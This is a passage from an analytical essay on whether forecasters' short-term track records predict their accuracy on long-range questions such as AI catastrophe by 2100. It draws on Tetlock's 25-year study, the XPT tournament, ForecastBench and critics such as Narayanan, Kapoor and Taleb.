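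Forecasters can differ in accuracy and still agree on a particular question. Ben could be a better forecaster than Ana at every horizon and still give the same probability of an AI catastrophe, in which case it would make no difference which of them the user trusted on that question.

### Average accuracy at longer horizons

Most of the existing evidence is about average accuracy. In Tetlock's 2005 book, both specialists and generalists became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. People often cite the book for the claim that expert forecasts decline towards chance within about five years. Its main questions had horizons of one, three and five years, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that it had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond that. Kahneman went further than the book's evidence when he took it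 to show that accurate long-term political forecasting is more or less impossible.

Old technology forecasts cover longer horizons, but they make a poor test. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rely on anecdotes, citing a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly. The ideal evidence would come from planned experiments with many long-range forecasts of various kinds, but each experiment would take at least ten years. Even a careful review of old forecasts can usually measure only average accuracy, because few of the people who forecast the technology of 2000 also left a scored record on shorter-term questions.

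Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have many dated forecasts, so someone could plot accuracy against horizon, but the plot would be hard to interpret. Questions that stay open for years tend to cover different topics from questions that close in a week, and events that happened early are overrepresented among the long questions that have already resolved. Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question removes these differences. However, that comparison mostly measures how much the intervening news helped, and someone who needs a forecast for 2100 now won't have that news.

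The study by Tetlock and colleagues comes closest to the planned experiment. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups for probabilities at 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last answers could be scored in 2022. Each year's participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power after at least one verifiable test. The 1997 participants also considered 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success, and left out candidates for which the answer was obvious, such as Iceland.

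The forecasts were collected under poor conditions. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Participants counted as experts if they said they had specialised in the subject. There were 4 experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 on borders.

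The table gives their Brier scores and the score of a baseline that assigns every candidate the same probability, equal to the share that eventually changed. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses that share, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
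| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts' Brier scores worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but the 0.05 is more impressive. A low Brier score on rare events may reflect only their rarity. Only one of the 42 candidates on the two lists became a declared nuclear power within five years, so answering 0% for every candidate would also have scored 0.02. At 25 years, the same answers would have scored 0.12, much worse than the experts did.

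Rarity also makes it hard to compare accuracy across horizons. If a type of event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once is about 10% over 5 years, 40% over 25 years and 98% over 200 years. A forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly should expect Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.02. Her knowledge is equally good at all three horizons, but she seems much worse at 25 years than at 5 or 200 because the 25-year probability is closest to 50%.

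Accuracy can also be measured solely by how well forecasters rank the candidates. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators on the study, reports that the nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups.

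Average accuracy therefore fell with the horizon in this study, but the rate of decline on one subject is a poor guide to the rate on another. Tetlock and colleagues also extended their curves to 50 and 100 years. At 100 years, the nuclear experts would still beat someone who answers 50% to every question, while forecasts about borders would fall to that level just after 50 years. The projection adds little, because the curves were fitted to only three horizons and because always answering 50% is a very weak standard for events that seldom happen.

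Scores for a single rare event are the hardest to learn from. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear experts gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. Nobody used one, and over the 10- and 25-year questions the experts had a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73. On a question like this, whoever gives the lowest probability leads until the event happens, whether or not they understand the danger better. Likewise, Ben gives AI catastrophe a lower probability than Ana, so he will score slightly better than her each year until one happens.

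### Whether the same people stay ahead

The study's comparison of experts with non-experts hints that groups that are more accurate in the short term stay more accurate in the long term. The nuclear experts were more accurate than non-experts at 10 years and still were at 25. The experts on borders were no more accurate than non-experts at five years or later. Tetlock and colleagues don't report whether the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores, which is what someone relying on Ben's record would want to know.

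That correlation would probably be too high if calculated from these answers. Participants gave their probabilities for each country at all three horizons in one sitting, and a single event could count at every horizon. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 decided the outcome of the 5-, 10- and 25-year questions asked in 1997, so anyone who had given Pakistan high probabilities got credit three times. A better test would correlate each person's five-year scores on some countries with their 25-year scores on others.

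The experts' lead also depends on few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. At the 25-year horizon, the experts gave them average probabilities of 75%, 71% and 72%, while the non-experts gave them 54%, 51% and 52%. The experts also gave lower probabilities to several countries that never tested a weapon, such as Saudi Arabia (6%, compared with the non-experts' 14%). The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of candidate, survey year and horizon as separate observations, which makes the lead look more certain than it can be with only three proliferating countries.

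Near misses are another reason for doubt. The experts gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and the others gave it 46%, and Iran came close to building a weapon without declaring one. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had succeeded, and the experts' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they imagined an arms race that also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank to 0.36. The lead therefore seems fairly robust to changes in how events in the Middle East turned out. It is less clear whether it would hold for other subjects, since expertise helped on one of the two that Tetlock tested.

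Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that this difference arose because expertise should help most where causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country that builds a bomb needs identifiable technology and motives, whereas borders change for many local reasons. If he is right, the advantage that carried over to 25 years came from knowing the subject rather than from a general talent for forecasting. That would favour Ana's expertise over Ben's record if AI catastrophes have similarly regular causes, which nobody has shown.

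Even a lead in accuracy that lasts 25 years may be of no use for a century-long question. On nuclear war, the experts gave lower probabilities than the others at 10 years and at 25 years (11% compared with 18%), but the averages were nearly the same at 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%). Tetlock and colleagues conclude that they can't use what they know about forecasting skill to reduce uncertainty about nuclear war by 2097, because the better forecasters and the rest agree on that question.

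### What accurate forecasters believe about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute faced a similar obstacle in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the source of Ana's 12% and Ben's 2%. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and looked ahead anywhere from a couple of years to the end of the century. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction by then at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

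According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, even when the experts were answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

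However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The participants clearly knew more than the public, but the 38 questions gave them little opportunity to outperform the rules.

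#### The AI questions

The two groups nearly tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
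| Score on MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY: reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. In each row, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but if the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the evidence is nearer to 3 to 1.

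Superforecasters were closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

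One possible explanation for both results is that the experts expected more of new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This is only a guess, because the experts on AI and climate may not have been the same people. Another possible explanation is that the AI experts knew their field. The benchmark results give little reason to trust Ana's 12% if it comes from a habit of expecting dramatic change, and somewhat more if it comes from understanding how AI systems improve.

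#### Accuracy and beliefs

The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the main risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose views of long-term risk are most credible.

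For someone hoping to use the Faustian bargain strategy, the immediate consequence is that it would barely change the answer. If the user averages everyone's probabilities with weights based on accuracy, the result differs from the plain average by

*r* × *c* × *s*,

where *r* is the correlation between the weights and the probabilities, *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and *s* is the standard deviation of the probabilities. With *r* = 0.05, very uneven weights (*c* = 1) and probabilities that vary by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 0.75 points. The gap between Ana and Ben is ten points. Giving more weight to everyone with the title of superforecaster would move the answer more, but that would mean trusting the title, since the two groups' scores in this tournament were practically the same.

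The institute's finding doesn't show that skill fails to transfer. The institute compared forecasters' short-term scores with their beliefs. Testing transfer would require comparing those scores with their long-term scores, and the scores for 2100 don't exist yet.

A forecaster's score on any single question depends only on the outcome and the probability they gave. So if the most and least accurate participants gave the same range of probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2100, they will get the same range of scores on that question, whatever happens. The most accurate participants could still do better on the tournament's questions about 2030 and 2050, even if their catastrophe forecasts are no better than anyone else's. Similarly, Tetlock's nuclear experts scored better over 25 years but gave the same estimates as everyone else for the risk of nuclear war over a century.

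Noise could also hide a real connection between skill and belief. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. If only 30% of the variation in scores on the 38 questions reflects skill, which is a guess, random error also shrinks any correlation with skill to √0.3, or about 0.55, of its true size. A true correlation of about 0.27 between skill and estimates of risk, which is modest but large enough to matter, could therefore appear as 0.15 and fail to reach statistical significance.

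The risk estimates are noisy too. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less. If the format affected them at all, some of the differences in their estimates reflect how they use numbers rather than what they believe.

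Other track records give conflicting evidence. Clancy noted that people with lower estimates of risk were better at predicting other participants' forecasts. The institute is studying whether this ability is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting, but nobody knows yet. Another reader of the announcement looked at forecasters whom the writer Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his yearly contest. Three of them, the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus platform and Peter Wildeford, had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that this was a tiny sample from overlapping communities. Still, the comparison shows how easily someone could find an accurate forecaster who shares their view of AI.

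The correlation that matters most to Ana and Ben is between accuracy on AI questions alone and estimates of AI risk, and the institute's summary doesn't include it. The correlation might well be positive across all participants, because experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI outcomes and are also more worried about AI, but that could simply reflect the difference between the two groups. It would be more informative to know whether, within each group, the people who best predicted AI progress were the most worried. There is reason to expect a weak relationship, because Karger found that the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to most short-run questions.

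### Testing transfer sooner

Karger and colleagues say slow feedback is one of the main reasons forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Several tests could show, at least partly and well before the end of the century, whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term forecasts.

The best of these tests is already under way. The XPT's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to compare the same participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and eventually 2050. Participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, so the 2030 questions have a horizon of about eight years, and late revisions can't improve anyone's score. Comparing the 2024 and 2030 results would directly test whether accuracy carries over, although only from about two years to eight.

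It may be too small to give a clear answer. Suppose that the true correlation between skill at two years and skill at eight is 0.5, which would be very good news for the strategy, and that 40% of the variation in scores at each horizon reflects skill. The correlation between the scores themselves would then be only

0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.2.

With 169 participants, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.2 would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. But a reader of the announcement gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If only the people who stayed have usable answers, about 110 remain and the standard error rises to about 0.1. Even if short-term accuracy carries over strongly, the measured correlation could then easily fall short of two standard errors, so a disappointing result in 2030 would not justify abandoning track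 records.

A strong correlation, on the other hand, could come from a single surprise that lasted from 2022 to 2030, such as unexpectedly fast AI progress. The institute could check for this by comparing accuracy across subjects. If the people who did best on climate and nuclear questions by 2025 are also the best on AI questions in 2030, they probably have a more general skill. If early accuracy on AI predicts only later accuracy on AI, the user has learned that one view of AI stayed accurate for eight years.

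Some of the 2030 questions will be informative only if they resolve surprisingly. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI) exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, which is as weak as the evidence Ben would get from an uneventful century.

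People on both sides could commit in advance to what the results would mean. Tetlock and colleagues propose this for the dispute over whether expertise helps at long horizons. In their example, sceptics might predict that the advantage of experts beyond five years averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while optimists might predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both predictions follow a normal distribution, a well-designed study that found an advantage of 0.4, the size of the nuclear experts' lead, would favour the optimists by roughly 800 to 1. Forecasters and their critics could now make similar predictions about the correlation between scores in 2025 and 2030.

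#### Logic, simulations and the past

Some of the skills that long-range forecasting requires can be tested today. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independently of other years, should give a 63% chance of at least one in a century, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. Asking Ben for the risk over 5, 10 and 25 years might reveal whether he makes either mistake, which a year of AI questions won't do.

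Tetlock and colleagues checked their participants' answers against this formula. Most people who gave a risk of at least 10% for the first five years raised it too little for the later periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, which fits with their better scores, although a regression showed no significant difference between experts and others in how closely they followed it. Checking coherence is worthwhile, but a forecaster can be coherent and still have chosen the wrong yearly risk. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which people who expect AI to become more capable have good reason to reject.

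Researchers could also ask about periods that have already ended, but people know what happened. One solution is to remove the names, for example by giving forecasters thirty years of data about an unidentified country and asking where it stood 25 years later. Tetlock and colleagues suggest another, which is to use simulations of complex systems such as battlefields and financial markets. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times to learn the true probability of a rare disaster, which nobody can do with history. If a forecaster gives 2% and the simulation gives 12%, researchers can identify the error within hours. Such exercises would measure how people reason about long periods, but not what they know about AI, and it would remain uncertain how far success in a simulation carries over to the real world.

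#### AI forecasting systems

AI forecasting systems could be another test case, because researchers can ask the same system thousands of questions at every horizon. So far, their records are mostly short-range. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knew when the systems answered, so the answers could not have been in their training data. On a sample of these questions in 2024, expert forecasters did better than the best language model.

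The comparison has since become much closer, and people disagree about who is ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI models have probably reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disagrees in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It puts the superforecasters' Brier score on questions from prediction markets at about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. It also reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one remained there in April, after more questions had resolved. If the ranking can change this much in a month, short-term scores are still too unstable to be a good basis for testing whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term forecasts.

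A better test would use several language models trained only on text from before, say, 2005. Researchers could ask each model about the following month and the following 20 years, and score both sets of answers immediately because the outcomes are already known. If the models that did best on the one-month questions also did best on the 20-year questions, researchers would finally have direct evidence that short-term accuracy carries over to forecasts decades ahead. They would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis would appear to have predicted it.

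Even a clear result would apply only loosely to people. A larger model trained on more text is likely to be better than a smaller one at nearly everything, including forecasts at every horizon, so short-term accuracy could strongly predict long-term accuracy among models for reasons that don't apply to Ana and Ben. Models trained on the same text would also tend to make the same mistakes, so we would learn little from them about forecasters who disagree because they know different things. The experiment would be more useful for identifying the subjects in which short-term accuracy carries over. If one-month accuracy predicted 20-year accuracy for population and trade but not for new technologies, the user would have a specific reason to discount Ben's record when the question is about AI.

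## Why short-term skill may fail at long range

The 2030 results are years away, and even they may not settle whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. Until then, someone deciding how much weight to give Ben's record when judging a forecast about 2100 can look at the ways it might mislead. Each has its own warning signs, and some would weaken the strategy much more than others.

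### Slow feedback

People get better at short-term forecasting partly through practice. They give a probability, see what happens, work out what they missed and try again. Ben could do this a hundred times a year with questions about the next month, but only once or twice in a career with questions about the next 25 years. Sempere gives this as one reason to expect long-term prediction to be harder.

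If Ben's lead over Ana comes from practice, it should shrink on kinds of questions that neither of them has practiced on. The user can check how Ben did when he first started forecasting a subject. If he began no better than anyone else and moved ahead only as results came in, his skill probably depends on feedback that long-term questions won't provide. If he was ahead from the first batch of questions, he probably has a more general ability.

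The best reply is that people have forecast well over long horizons without such practice. Tetlock's nuclear experts almost certainly had feedback on few 25-year forecasts, yet they ranked countries almost as well at 25 years as at five. People can also practise on past events, using software that shows them only the information available at the time. Sempere considers such shortcuts imperfect.

### Habits that suit short horizons

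Practice can also teach habits that work only at short horizons. Sempere's example is the rule that things will change more slowly than you think, which is good advice for forecasting next month but may be bad advice for forecasting the next 30 years. Ben may not know that he follows this rule, because forecasters can pick up useful intuitions without knowing where they came from.

Suppose that an alliance has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, and that Ben habitually estimates such risks at half their true value. His forecast for the next year is 2.5%, which worsens his expected Brier score by only 0.0006, too little to detect in any realistic tournament. Over 25 years, the true chance that the alliance ends is 72%, but Ben's yearly figure implies 47%. This worsens his expected score by 0.064, about a hundred times as much.

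If Ben's errors are one-sided, with the world repeatedly changing more than he expected, he probably has this habit. The 2022 tournament gives some reason to suspect it in superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. However, expecting little change is often right over decades too. A forecaster who knows about the habit can correct for it, and the user can do so by raising Ben's yearly figure if there is enough evidence to say by how much.

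### Rare events missing from the record

A record can rank two forecasters wrongly even if neither has bad habits. Two more fictional forecasters, Carla and Dan, each give a yearly probability for some catastrophe. The true probability is 2%. Carla says 2% and Dan says 0.1%.

| | Carla (2%) | Dan (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score in a quiet year | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score in a year with a catastrophe | 0.9604 | 0.9980 |
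| Expected Brier score per year | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |

Carla has the better expected score because she knows the true risk. But the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and after a quiet decade Dan is ahead. He has a 36% chance of still being ahead after 50 years. Sempere makes the same point about pandemics. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 2%, people who say it is roughly 0% will have the better record until one occurs, which will take decades on average.

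Waiting for more data takes far too long. Carla's expected advantage is only 0.00036 a year, and the yearly differences vary so much that this advantage would take about 870 years to reach two standard errors. The logarithmic score reduces that to about 420 years, but Dan also scores better on it after a quiet decade.

A quiet decade is still some evidence for Dan's view. He gave it a probability of 99% and Carla gave it 82%, so it favours him by 1.2 to 1. Carla's Brier score is 400 times as large as Dan's, but that does not show that he is much the better forecaster. To avoid being misled by the scores, the user can remove every question on which both forecasters gave the event a very low probability and it did not happen, then check whether Dan still leads on the rest.

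The best way to address this problem is to ask forecasters about many kinds of rare event at once. With 100 independent risks of 2% a year, about two would occur in a typical year, and the user could collect 870 results in under nine years. This would measure skill with small probabilities in general, but the user would still have to assume that someone who is good at estimating the risk of dam failures and currency crises is also good at estimating the risk from AI.

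#### Whether a record can ever show this skill

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record can establish who is good at estimating the risk of human extinction from AI, partly because the event is so unlike anything people have forecast before. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it. The long wait for an outcome is another barrier, although Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers might get around it by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

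Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether he systematically overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that a user would need around a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score.

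These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which questions each gets outweighs the tiny difference between them. If they forecast the same events, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 events would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and the rest wouldn't help distinguish F from G because they agree on them. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, most likely none will happen, but there would be only a 5% chance of that if his forecasts were right.

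A forecasting record can expose people who overestimate small risks if it covers enough of those risks. AI extinction has no large set of comparable events to ask about, so the argument depends mainly on how unusual the event is. Narayanan and Kapoor say unusualness is a matter of degree. Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the eurozone looked unprecedented in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

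They also suspect that forecasters' estimates are too high. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasts near zero when the event happens, so they think that forecasters who are unsure of a risk will report the upper end of their range. However, a high figure can be reasonable. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5% should report about 0.5%, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. That is 50 times the figure she considers most likely.

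Narayanan and Kapoor do accept track records as evidence for nearer and more ordinary events. They say that skill at predicting when AI will reach milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict such milestones well in future. They also say that if they had to rely on one group's estimates of extinction risk, they would choose forecasting experts over AI experts, because past research found that domain experts forecast worse. That preference is a modest version of the Faustian bargain strategy, and the near-tie between the two groups in the 2022 tournament weakens the case for it.

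A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restricting AI development would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a view about who should have to justify a policy, and it gives the user no reason to think that 2% is closer to the truth than 12%.

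#### When the size of the loss matters

Carla and Dan's question is only whether a catastrophe happens. Taleb (2019), a former options trader, objects in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that the answer to such a question is often not what people need. He describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The trader's view and his bet are consistent because a fall, though less likely, could be large enough to make the bet profitable on average. Scoring his yes-or-no predictions would miss his judgement of how large a fall could be.

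On Ana and Ben's question, an event that kills a tenth of humanity and an event that kills everyone both count as 1. How much this matters depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely. If losses follow a bell curve, those beyond a high threshold are mostly just beyond it, so the probability of crossing the threshold is nearly all that anyone needs to know. Many real losses are closer to a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). The average loss among events beyond a threshold *K* is then

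*K* × α/(α − 1).

Taleb uses α = 1.16, which corresponds to a fifth of the people owning four-fifths of the land. With that value, the average is more than seven times the threshold. The multiple for Ana and Ben's question would be smaller, about 2.9, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. That is still a large difference, and a yes-or-no score doesn't measure it.

The probability of a loss and its expected size can move in opposite directions. In another of Taleb's examples, the average loss stays fixed while the uncertainty around it grows. As the parameter for uncertainty rises from 1 to 3, the chance of an above-average loss falls from 31% to 7%, but the share of the expected total that comes from such losses rises from 69% to 93%. Someone who looked only at the probability would think the danger had fallen. Taleb therefore says that a good record on yes-or-no questions is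 "likely to be a reverse indicator" of real performance in some settings. His mathematics shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that actual forecasters with good Brier scores are worse at judging the size of disasters.

Taleb would rather judge people by their accumulated gains and losses. But he notes that this takes far more data when losses follow a power law, and data on rare events are already too scarce for the Brier score. A more practical step is to ask Ben for several probabilities, such as the chances that AI kills at least a million, a hundred million and a billion people. If two forecasters agree on the first but differ on the last, the user at least knows that they disagree about severity.

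Taleb and several co-authors later called superforecasting a "masquerade" for trying to assess extreme risks with tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the IARPA research was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to assess extreme risks. Its organisers chose events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and the research succeeded on those questions. Tetlock and his colleagues argue that improving such probabilities is compatible with preparing for extremes, and illustrate this with a warning system.

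| Share of real threats that officials want to catch | False alarms with ordinary forecasters | False alarms with superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. The figures are hypothetical, though roughly in line with accuracy in the tournament. Better forecasters reduce false alarms even for someone who shares Taleb's worries and insists on catching 99% of threats. However, the benefit is smallest for the most cautious officials, whose false alarm rate falls by 6 percentage points, compared with 17 for those content to catch 84% of threats.

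Tetlock and colleagues add that caution requires judgements of probability. Taleb's group agrees that some warnings are frivolous, but identifying those warnings requires judging how likely they are to come true. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two groups in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepting that expert judgement may be the best available evidence on AI catastrophe but recommending that officials also use tools other than probabilities.

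This is a good defence of forecasting research, but it gives the Faustian bargain strategy little support. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, that nobody has tested how rare events must be for this to happen, and that it might take centuries to learn who is well calibrated. Anyone who relies on Ben for a 2% forecast has to hope that the benefits last well beyond the range in which researchers have measured them.

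### Changes in how the world works

Even a long record of forecasting common events may come from a period unlike the one being forecast. The essay *Predicting, forecasting, and superforecasting* (2016) distinguishes social processes by how they change. Population grows smoothly and is the easiest to project. The spread of a disease or a protest movement is continuous but has sharp turning points, and stock prices jump at random. A forecaster who extends recent trends will do well on population for decades, but on an epidemic only until it reaches a turning point.

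Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a change so large that old patterns stop holding. Only 3% of one-year questions will cover a year with such a change, so Ben's record will almost entirely reflect how well he forecasts while the old patterns hold. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such change is 53%. Sempere suspects that something like this could affect today's forecasters, who may have adapted to a period of comparatively slow technological change just as start-ups adapted to low interest rates.

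The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the example of trying to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting the deaths it has caused so far and extending the trend. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and if there were enough, the estimate would probably be very low. But it would describe current AI, whereas people are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

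To check whether Ben's usual lead depends on stable conditions, the user can look at forecasts he made shortly before a past upheaval, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, leaving out any he revised afterwards. If the lead disappears in those forecasts, it probably does. Another warning sign is a long-term question that is itself about an upheaval, as Ana and Ben's is.

Upheavals make nearly everyone's forecasts worse, but they don't necessarily change who forecasts best. Ana's knowledge of current AI systems could go out of date as quickly as Ben's habits. Some of Tetlock's nuclear forecasts dated from 1988, shortly before the Cold War ended, and the experts still did better than the others across the two surveys combined. This is mildly reassuring, although only four of the experts answered in 1988.

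### Errors that compound

An AI catastrophe would be the last in a chain of events. For example, companies would have to build sufficiently capable systems, people would have to deploy them widely, and both safeguards and attempts to regain control would have to fail. Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. If the chain has six steps and Ana gives each a 70% chance given the ones before it, she gets 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If Ben gives each step 52%, he gets about 2%.

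A user could detect an error of 18 percentage points per step with about 100 independent questions on similar events. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the right probability for each of six steps is 70% and a forecaster says 65%, the final probability falls from 12% to 7.5%, but it would take about 1,300 questions to show that the forecaster was wrong. Errors in the same direction distort the result most. If all six estimates are 10% too low relative to the true values, the result is 47% too low, whereas independent errors of that size would partly cancel and typically leave it about 25% too high or too low.

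In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock discussed thinkers who believe that prediction fails because of how the world works. Collins's summary of the book's arguments, *Why prediction is pointless*, begins with those who see history as path-dependent, meaning that early accidents determine which later events are possible. People still admire Keynes's 1919 warning about the consequences of the peace terms for Germany, which shows how far foresight can go in such a world. Tetlock and colleagues note that even the shrewdest observer at the time could not have predicted the particular events that followed, such as the rise of the Nazi Party and the appeasement of Hitler.

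The user can check for this problem by asking Ben to break his 2% into steps. If a small change to one step changes the total a lot, or if most of the steps are unlike anything in his record, his accuracy on single events is a poor guide to his accuracy on the whole chain.

The best reply is that some outcomes don't depend on a particular path. Treisman, one of the commentators on the 25-year forecasts, found that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to forecast over the long term than the short term. Presumably many different events can lead a richer country to become democratic, so a forecaster can foresee the result without knowing which events will happen. If there are also many routes to an AI catastrophe, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single route will underestimate the risk.

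#### System effects and the middle zone

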